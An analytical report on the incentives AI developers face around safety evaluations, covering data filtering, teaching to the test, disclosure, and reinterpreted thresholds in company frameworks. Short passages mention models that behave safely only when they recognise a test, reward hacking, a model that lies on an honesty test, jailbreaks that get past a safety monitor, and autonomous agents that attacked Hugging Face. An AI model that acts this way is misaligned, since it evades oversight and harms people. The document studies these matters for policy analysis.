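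The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example in a scientific paper containing the answer. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with further training. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on conduct. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help make a weapon, but not to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering would therefore help a developer much less if it expected a test of whether its model deceives people.

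Two later studies suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered one with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 99%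 as much on other proteins.

Undoing this is cheap, however. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of even their largest model with about $80 of computing time, and they estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data. The dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, so finding the data may be the larger obstacle. Reversal matters most for models whose weights are public or stolen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists as unsolved the question of whether a larger model could piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless material.

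There is less evidence that developers filter data because they expect to be tested. Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, do cite the company's scaling policy as a reason for their experiment. They trained pairs of models with and without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful, and accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. But that accuracy was low to begin with, and the post describes an experiment, not a released product. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that publicly mentioned filtering had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much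 of this filtering is a response to the frameworks, or whether it goes much beyond the topics on the tests.

### Getting better only at what the test measures

A developer that removed only the documents most useful for answering the test questions might get the same low score and leave other hazards in place. In a 1991 analysis of this kind of problem, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks move their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results, for example, has less reason to teach anything that isn't in the exam.

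Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the result to AI models in training. They assume that an AI divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, and that a test covers only some of them. The same mathematics can describe a developer. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff to divide between two equally important hazards, and protection against each hazard grows as the square root of the staff assigned to it. Total protection is greatest with 50 staff on each.

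Now suppose that the test covers only the first hazard, and that the developer gives weight λ to the test result and 1 − λ to safety itself. If the test result counts as much as real protection, the first hazard has a weight of λ + (1 − λ), or 1, and the second has a weight of 1 − λ. With square-root returns, the developer assigns staff in proportion to the squares of these weights. If λ is 0.5, it assigns 80 people to the first hazard and 20 to the second. Measured protection rises by 26%, while total protection falls by 5%. If λ is 0.8, the split is 96 to 4. Measured protection then rises by 39% while total protection falls by 17%, so anyone who saw only the test results would wrongly think the developer was becoming much safer.

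The loss in total protection depends heavily on the fixed budget. If the company hired 11% more safety staff because it expected a test, that would offset the loss when λ is 0.5, though the second hazard would still get less attention than before. So the argument is a weak reason not to test at all, but a better reason to keep changing the test and to cover more hazards.

Covering hazards gets harder as models use more tools, because tools can also go wrong in combination. Wang and Huang show that if every pair of tools matters, ten tools give at least 55 things to check and twenty give at least 210. A developer that doubled its testing each time it doubled the number of tools would therefore cover a smaller and smaller share of what could go wrong. This is a theoretical result, and one good test may cover many combinations at once.

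Karnofsky's account is some evidence that this kind of distortion has happened at a developer. Anthropic's security work focused on protecting the model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes such large files harder to steal. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it took effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. He also wonders whether very strong protection against jailbreaks on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many. These are one insider's impressions, and nobody has measured what the company neglected.

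Volkswagen is an extreme example of this. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the carmaker had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test, but on the road they produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had first noticed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal cost it more than €30 billion. The people responsible presumably expected not to get caught, and under Becker's rule even a huge penalty has little effect if p is close to zero.

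No leading AI developer is publicly known to have deliberately built a model to behave safely only during safety evaluations. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat emissions tests on purpose, but an AI model could learn something similar by accident if its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. The developer could then benefit from the good result even though nobody decided to cheat. How hard the developer looks for such behaviour depends partly on what it would lose by finding it.

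### Testing gently and staying under the limit

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, for example by giving it many attempts or training it further on the task. A developer that loses from a high score has a reason not to try very hard. Suppose thorough testing would raise a dangerous model's chance of failing from 30% to 60%. With D at 5, as in the earlier example, the developer's expected payoff would fall by about 1.1, and thorough testing also takes more time and money.

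Developers also have incentives to test their models well, at least in some fields. Customers pay for models that write and repair software well, so developers already have good reasons to find out how capable a model is at tasks close to hacking. They have much less commercial reason to find out whether it could help someone produce a pathogen, so weak testing is a bigger worry in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer also has some reason to want accurate results because it bears part of the harm if it releases a dangerous model by mistake.

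There is no public evidence that a leading developer has weakened its tests on purpose. The pressure Karnofsky described is a motive to do so, but he denies that it led to unreasonable conclusions. Deliberately weak testing is also hard to prove because it looks the same as rushed testing, and Anthropic has said that its original testing schedule led to rushed work. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even attacks designed to be as strong as possible show only the minimum a model can do, because someone else may find a better method.

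Rules that require developers to show their systems are safe reduce the problem, because a half-hearted test should then count against the developer. But this works only if whoever judges the safety case knows how much effort went into the testing and is willing to reject the case.

Some rules depend on how much computing power a developer used in training, so developers can also avoid them by training with less. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company planning a training run 10% above that limit could shrink it slightly and avoid the extra duties. It could also use more computing power to have the finished model work longer on each answer, which does not count toward the limit.

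Businesses respond to limits like this. Many French labour laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. No comparable study has shown AI developers clustering below a computing limit, and the largest developers would have little reason to do so. A company whose planned run is five times the limit would have to cut it by 80%, giving up far more than it would save on testing. Smaller developers whose plans are already close to the limit are more likely to stay below it to avoid testing. The models they build there will also become more capable over time, because better training methods get more out of the same computing power.

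## What a release tells outsiders about safety

Most customers and governments can't test a new AI model as thoroughly as its developer can, so they have to decide how reassuring it is that the developer tested the model and then released it. A release is good evidence that a model passed only if developers hold back the models that fail. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s, mostly in markets for jobs, insurance and used cars.

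### When passing means something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can't tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. A good worker produces 2 and a poor one produces 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model, but a unit of it costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker 0.5. If the employer requires 1.5 units, a good worker who gets them nets 1.25 and a poor worker nets 0.5, while either would get 1 without them. Only good workers get the education, so the employer can tell the two apart.

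Education fails to sort the two groups if it is equally hard for both, because they then make the same choice. It also fails if the employer pays everyone the same wage, because neither group has a reason to get educated. Similarly, a safety evaluation can sort safe models from unsafe ones only if passing is harder for unsafe models and failing has consequences.

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass a safety evaluation whether or not it is safe. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats an evaluation as well designed if the AI can't distinguish it from deployment. It is also easier for an unsafe model to pass if its developer can repeat the test until it does.

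In signalling, the side that knows more takes a costly step to prove its quality, as Spence's workers do, while in screening the side that knows less sets the terms. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) describes insurers that don't know which customers are likely to have accidents. They can offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a lower one. High-risk customers choose full cover because they expect to need it, and low-risk customers accept partial cover to save money, so the insurer learns each customer's risk from the policy they choose.

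A government could do something similar with AI developers. Suppose it lets them choose between a restricted release and a full release, but a full release requires a $2 billion bond that the developer forfeits after a serious accident. A full release is worth $500 million more. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 5% expects to lose $100 million of its bond and chooses the full release. One that puts the chance at 40% expects to lose $800 million and chooses the restricted one.

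Self-selection works only if developers know their own risk, as Rothschild and Stiglitz assume insurance customers do. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its model was safe would still post the bond. Developers run safety evaluations partly because they don't know how dangerous their models are, so self-selection can't replace testing.

### What overrides do to the evidence

Suppose 20% of new models are unsafe, and a test flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 safe models. What outsiders can infer about a model's safety from its release depends on how many of these 240 flagged models the developers release anyway.

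| Share of flagged models released | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Unsafe share of all releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 40 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 728 | 56 | 7.1% |
| 50% | 760 | 120 | 13.6% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. But if developers override every flag, 20% of released models are unsafe, the same share outsiders would expect if they didn't know about the test.

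Outsiders seldom know the override rate, so they have to guess. Someone who thinks a developer is equally likely to respect all flags or ignore them all should also put the risk of a released model at about 14%. A developer that would have respected every flag gets much less credit for its releases than it deserves, because it can't prove that it would have.

A developer that claims to override only false alarms would need to identify them very accurately to avoid raising the unsafe share of released models. In the example, a third of the flagged models are safe. If developers released only those, the unsafe share would fall slightly, from 5.3% to 4.8%. But if they released 80% of the safe flagged models and 20% of the unsafe ones, it would rise to 8.4%. To keep it at 5.3%, they would have to be 36 times as likely to release a safe flagged model as an unsafe one. A few exceptions may therefore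 make releases less informative even if each is well argued.

Overrides can also make safety harder to sell. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) summarises George Akerlof's analysis of a similar problem with used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car offer a price based on average quality. If that price is too low for the owners of good cars, those owners leave the market, and mostly bad cars remain.

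Suppose customers would pay $100 for access to a safe model and $50 for an unsafe one. If developers respect every flag, customers who know this will pay about $97 for any released model. They will pay about $93 if developers override half the flags and $90 if developers override all of them. A developer that spends $95 per customer to provide a safe model can therefore cover its costs only if developers respect every flag. The argument is weaker for dangers such as biological weapons. Most of the harm from these falls on people who never bought anything, so customers may not pay much extra for safety.

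### Choosing a favourable test

So far the test has been fixed, but developers often design their own. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a developer can gain quite a lot from designing the test, even if it reports the results honestly and everyone knows how the test works.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report everything he finds. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. He does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. She therefore convicts 60% of all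 defendants, even though she knows exactly what the prosecutor has done.

Now suppose an AI developer needs approval from a regulator, who approves a model only if it is at least 90% likely to be safe. As before, 20% of models are unsafe, so the regulator would reject an untested one. The developer's best choice is a test that all safe models and about 44% of unsafe ones pass. A model that passes is then 90% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves it.

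| Per 1,000 models | Perfect test | Test from the earlier example | Developer's preferred test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 760 | 889 |
| Unsafe but approved | 0 | 40 | 89 |
| Safe but rejected | 0 | 80 | 0 |

With a 90% standard, the regulator in effect considers one unsafe release as bad as nine safe releases are good. Under the developer's preferred test, the harm from the 89 unsafe models cancels out the benefit of the 800 safe ones. The regulator would have done just as well by rejecting every model without testing, and much better by using the earlier test, even though that test rejects 80 safe models.

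The developer's test never raises a false alarm, but that alone does not show that the test is good. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, when a party chooses the test that is best for itself, the outcome it likes least occurs only when that outcome is certainly right. A developer could truthfully say that every model its test had failed was dangerous, but outsiders would learn more by asking how many dangerous models had passed.

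A stricter regulator would get a better test. If it demanded 95% confidence that a model is safe, the developer could get only about 42 unsafe models approved. But a regulator whose real standard is 90% would be tempted to approve a model that was 92% likely to be safe, so it has a commitment problem of its own. Having someone other than the developer choose the test would avoid this problem.

The result depends on the developer being unable to hide or distort what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some fields. Major medical journals, for example, consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that, if the audience fully understands the developer's incentives, a developer that can hide results gains no more than one that can't. An audience that doesn't know how lenient the test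 is can make worse mistakes.

A developer's incentive to run an informative test also depends on whether the regulator would reject an untested model. If outsiders would accept the model untested, a developer interested only in approval gains nothing from an informative test and may prefer one that reveals nothing. Developers that can release models without anyone's permission are closer to this position, though they may still test well for reasons other than winning approval.

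### Whether silence gives bad news away

A developer might withhold a bad result, but there is an argument that this won't work. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller of apples in closed boxes that can hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples in it he would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, if he says "at least six", there must be exactly six. The seller can't gain by being vague, so he tells the whole truth.

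By Grossman's reasoning, AI developers with the best test results would publish them first. Those that stayed silent would then look worse than average, so the best of them would publish too, and this would continue until only the developers with the worst results had nothing to gain from publishing. Grossman found that this works even for a monopolist that sells to each customer only once. If this also holds for AI, a law against lying would be enough, without a law requiring disclosure.

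Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman and a sceptical buyer, but noted that the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. This condition is hard to meet for AI because outsiders may not know which tests a developer ran, or whether a test produced a clear result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that if tests are sometimes inconclusive, a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

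Suppose 20% of models are unsafe and developers publish only good results. Suppose also that the safety test is inconclusive for 30% of models, whether safe or unsafe, and correct for the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 560 get a published pass. The developers of the other 440 stay silent, and 200 of those models are unsafe, so outsiders should think a model with no published result has a 45% chance of being unsafe. That is higher than the original 20%, but for a developer that knows its model failed, it is much better than the 100% that Grossman's argument would imply. If only 5% of tests were inconclusive, the figure would be 83%.

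Statements also have to be easy to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate is more like the doctor's. Publishing can also do harm, since details of a biology test might help an attacker. A developer can therefore give a respectable reason for staying silent, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is the true one.

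Readers who could check every fact in a release may not have time to do so. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported. She learns less than she would from a complete report, though she isn't fooled on average. Something similar probably happens when a developer runs dozens of tests and most people read only its announcement.

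If a developer promised before a test to publish the results, its silence afterward would be much harder to explain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also scored its twelve frameworks on whether they committed the developer to sharing evaluation results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, with a commitment to give summaries to the public and its staff and to inform government bodies. OpenAI scored 64%. It promised to publish the factors relevant to major deployments but made no promise to alert anyone if a model reached the Critical level. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform governments of some serious results but did not commit to publishing them.

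These scores cover written promises, and a company can disclose more than it promised, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. But if a company never promised to disclose, outsiders can infer little from its silence. None of the twelve developers committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a compromise for outside assessors who work inside a developer. The developer could block publication of their findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Outsiders would then know that an assessment had taken place, and could draw their own conclusions if no findings were published. However, if developers often had legitimate reasons to keep findings secret, a blocked report would be only weak evidence of a bad result.

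### Tests that block nothing

Test results are informative to outsiders who can see them, even if developers release every flagged model. In the override example, a model that passes has a 5.3% chance of being unsafe and a flagged one has a 67% chance. Suppose a business would gain $1 million from using a safe model and lose $6 million from using an unsafe one. Without test results, it would lose an average of $400,000 per model, so it uses none. With them, it can avoid the flagged models and use those that passed, for an average gain of about $630,000 each.

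Publishing safety test results protects users who want a safe model but does nothing to stop someone who wants a dangerous one. That person may even use a high score on a weapons test to choose a model. Publishing results is therefore a better substitute for delaying a release when the main risk is that the model will fail its own users than when the main risk is deliberate misuse.

Staff who learn of a bad result can argue against a release or resign over it, which makes it harder for the developer to go ahead. OpenAI's framework lets employees request summaries of test results. Rivals can treat a high score as a warning that their own next models may be just as capable, and start on safeguards earlier. They may also speed up their own work in response. A government that learns of a new cyberattack capability before release can urge hospitals and power companies to fix their security holes,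 but a report published on release day gives them no time to do so before the model is out.

Removing the consequence may also lead to more honest testing, because a developer that loses nothing by failing has little reason to make the test easy. Publishing the results brings back some of that reason, because bad publicity also harms the developer. Confidential reporting to a government would avoid the publicity, but customers would then learn nothing from the test.

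## Reinterpreting the result or the threshold

A developer that has promised to act if its model fails an evaluation can instead decide that the model did not fail, because its own staff usually judge the result. If outsiders accept that judgment, the developer can skip the promised action without appearing to break its word.

The argument doesn't have to be very convincing to change the decision. In the earlier example with a rival six months behind, the developer complied because complying cost $400 million and reneging cost $600 million. Of that $600 million, $400 million came from lost trust, departing staff and an expected fine, and $200 million was the developer's share of the expected harm. If the developer instead argues that the threshold doesn't apply, and has an even chance of being believed, the first part falls to $200 million and releasing the model costs as much as complying.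 If the argument is any more convincing than that, the developer releases the model.

### Where judgment comes in

Some thresholds are too vague to settle a dispute. OpenAI counts a model as High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review from April 2025, pointed out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which the reviewer thought gave almost no indication of how good they had to be.

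Test scores leave room for judgment too. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, then makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a good reason for this: its practice networks have no defenders to notice an attack and respond, so a model could do well on them and still fail against a real company. But the same flexibility would let a developer explain away a result it didn't like.

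Even a precise limit leaves room to argue about which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Gallagher replied that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

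Gallagher describes Google making a similar argument in February 2026. An update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google said the older evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later added that it had run further safety tests.

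A developer can also rewrite the threshold or the consequence as its models approach the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical level. This alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI had stated in the framework since April 2025 that it expected to update it before any model got that far. But the expected update also meant that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what the company would have to do. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this requirement allowed OpenAI to end the halt by writing the standard down, although another passage also required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development.

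The definition of Critical was unclear too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, several safety experts thought the models had probably reached Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but thought OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise, because the definition requires a model to find unknown security holes "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones used in the attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard.

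### Acting without proof

A developer can avoid this argument by applying the safeguards without settling whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is called precautionary activation. As of May 2025, Anthropic had to do this whenever it could no longer make the positive case, described earlier, that a model was far enough below a threshold.

That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a company trial, people who used Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It activated its AI Safety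 Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which required the classifiers described earlier and tighter security for the model's weights.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. It also added a two-stage monitor: a fast program flags conversations about biology, and a slower one determines whether to block them.

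Google DeepMind builds some of this caution into its rules by using alert thresholds. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It thought a later version might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. This was much less of a burden than treating the model as if it had reached the critical level, and Google could keep the model on the market while it prepared.

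GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first OpenAI model to pass the marks on all three of the company's main cybersecurity tests. It completed 80% of the attack scenarios on OpenAI's practice networks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and scored 90% on a test of finding and exploiting holes in web applications, up from 87%. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate set from Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI treated the model as High because the company could not rule that level out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the stronger claim that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

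OpenAI required customers who often used its riskier cyber functions to verify their identity. It also accepted many false alarms from its monitor. In a deliberately difficult test, only about 24% of the answers the monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to detect.

Activating safeguards as a precaution avoids a dispute over whether the model crossed the threshold, but people can still dispute whether the safeguards are good enough. Before the release, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the monitor with universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on every test request. The UK's AI Security Institute made a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the red-teamers' findings should not block the release, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps. That may well be right, since someone who fools the monitor could still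 lose their account. But the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk sets no numerical limit, so an outsider can't say how many jailbreaks would have been too many.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework lists two kinds of safeguards for a model that is High in cyber capability. One kind stops customers from misusing the model. The other protects OpenAI if the model acts against the company's wishes while staff are using it on a large scale. OpenAI applied the first kind to GPT-5.3-Codex, but did not claim to meet the standard for the second.

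The Midas Project complained that this violated the framework, and therefore SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the second kind of safeguard was required only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long and harmful operation without human direction. Its tests and its own experts had found no such ability. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

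The text supports both readings. The list of safeguards for High cyber capability contains no condition about autonomy. But the description of the danger beside it says that models could undermine OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A separate table requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. If every High cyber model already needed those safeguards, that rule would add little for cyber.

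Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the requirement didn't look ambiguous to him. But the outside review from April 2025 had already noted that the text was unclear and that the safeguards might be required only if a model had long-range autonomy. Its author was not sympathetic to OpenAI, describing the company as "very untrustworthy on AI safety". OpenAI therefore did not invent the ambiguity ten months later to release a model, though it may have welcomed it.

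OpenAI's case is weaker on the evidence. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also admits that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for the safeguards report that the rule requires. US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This falls short of OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, but it makes it harder to defend a confident claim that the model lacks that capability.

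OpenAI also used two different standards of proof for the same model. It treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both questions, its own reading of the rule would probably still have required the safeguards. This argument against OpenAI is stronger than the one about wording because it doesn't depend on what an unclear sentence meant.

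The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Those models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so the attack doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which its frontier models used tools.

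### When the tests run out

Tests stop being useful for ruling out a danger once models pass them. Anthropic had this problem with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Its policy treated a model as clearly below the threshold if it could not do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

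By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its models had roughly reached the cutoff scores on its automated tests, and it relied mainly on surveying staff. None of the 18 heavy users it surveyed thought Opus 4.5 could fully do a junior researcher's job. In February 2026, none of the 16 staff surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could become able to replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools.

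Asking people who use a model every day makes sense, since they see it fail in ways that a test may miss. But they also have a stake in the company and may know what burdens a "yes" would place on it. The question was also demanding, because a model that did 95% of a junior researcher's work would not "fully automate" it. Staff could truthfully answer "no" while the model took over most of the job.

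Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new policy replaced AI R&D-4 and the next threshold, AI R&D-5, with a single threshold. A model now meets it if it can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which is how Anthropic had previously interpreted AI R&D-5. Anthropic thus removed the lower threshold, along with the commitment to write an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

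It looks bad to remove a threshold just after the tests can no longer show that models are below it, but Anthropic had already done much of the work that declaring this one crossed would have required. AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 security that Anthropic already had, plus the written case. Anthropic had also promised a report on the risk of sabotage for models more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 before changing the policy. Williams and Freund add that the Risk Reports under the new policy may contain some of the same analysis.

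### Do developers find what they can afford?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that developers declare a threshold crossed, or act as if it were, when the required safeguard is ready and affordable, and find reasons to wait when it isn't.

| Case | What crossing would require | Was it ready? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Misuse protections and tighter security | Largely | Acted as if crossed |
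| ChatGPT agent, biology | Misuse safeguards | Yes | Acted as if crossed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks | Safeguards for the critical level | In progress | Declared an alert, but not the critical level |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, misuse by customers | Misuse safeguards | Yes | Acted as if crossed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, use inside OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards | No | Said the requirement didn't apply |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research | Existing security and a written case | Mostly | Not crossed, but published a similar report |

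Most of the table is consistent with this, but honest developers would produce much the same pattern. Under OpenAI's framework, the company is supposed to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, so the safeguards should be ready at about the time a model crosses it. OpenAI says it did this in June 2025, when it described how it was strengthening safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology. It released ChatGPT agent a month later.

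The cyber ratings have the same problem. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be "very capable" but below High. A sceptic could say that OpenAI waited to give a High rating until its safeguards were ready, since the GPT-5.3-Codex card describes months of work on them. But the new model also did much better on the practice networks. Because the safeguards and the higher score arrived together, it is unclear from this case which led to the High rating.

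A better test would keep the evidence of danger fixed and vary only how burdensome acting on it would be. The GPT-5.3-Codex case comes closest. OpenAI was uncertain about both cyber capability and autonomy, but it resolved the doubt in favour of safeguards only for cyber capability, where it had them. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it is only one case, and the doubts differed because OpenAI had several positive signs of High cyber capability and fewer of autonomy.

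Astra is the best evidence against it, because OpenAI rated the model Critical even though its rule for that level was the most demanding it had. But denying that the model was Critical might also have harmed OpenAI by then, because the attack on Hugging Face had already led experts to ask whether the company was breaking its rules. So readiness is probably only part of the explanation. A developer that compares D with R would also declare that a threshold with demanding requirements had been crossed if it expected nobody to believe a denial.

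Opus 4.6 also fits poorly. If developers simply declared a threshold crossed whenever they could meet the resulting requirements, Anthropic had little reason not to declare AI R&D-4 crossed. The staff it surveyed may have answered honestly. Six cases are far too few to measure how common this kind of bias is, especially since outsiders hear little about models that developers privately judged to be nowhere near a threshold.

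### Pressure and the grey zone

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's higher thresholds, for weapons and for automated research, is the best testimony about pressure on these decisions. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring that a model had passed either one could have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public. He felt pressure both to find that the models lacked the capabilities and to conclude that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

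Karnofsky has reasons both to admit the pressure and to deny that it had any effect. The pressure supports his case for the new policy, which he led, and the denial protects his employer. His admission is still more informative than a company's usual assurance, because critics can use it against Anthropic. The denial is less informative than it sounds, because several conclusions can be reasonable when the evidence is unclear, and pressure can determine which one a company reaches without anyone making an unreasonable call.

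He thinks the evidence will often be unclear. There may be a very wide gap, which he calls the grey zone, between the point where a developer can no longer show that a risk is low and the point where it can convince most people that the risk is high. Anthropic entered the grey zone with Opus 4. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial whose results it had not yet published.

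Early advocates of these policies, including Karnofsky, had expected a developer to reach a clear threshold, announce that AI had become dangerous and press governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to be both early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the warning to persuade people. A company that stops while the evidence is ambiguous can't prove it had to. Rivals may treat the pause as an opportunity, and the public may see the warning as a false alarm, which would make the next one less effective.

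This is a strong argument against requiring one company to stop whenever it can't prove safety, but a weaker one for carrying on as usual, because an uncertain risk can still be large. Suppose the evidence leaves a 20% chance that releasing a model adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $300 billion. The expected harm is $600 million. A delay that removed that risk could be worth a few hundred million dollars, even though the model is probably harmless. The developer would pay for the delay, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

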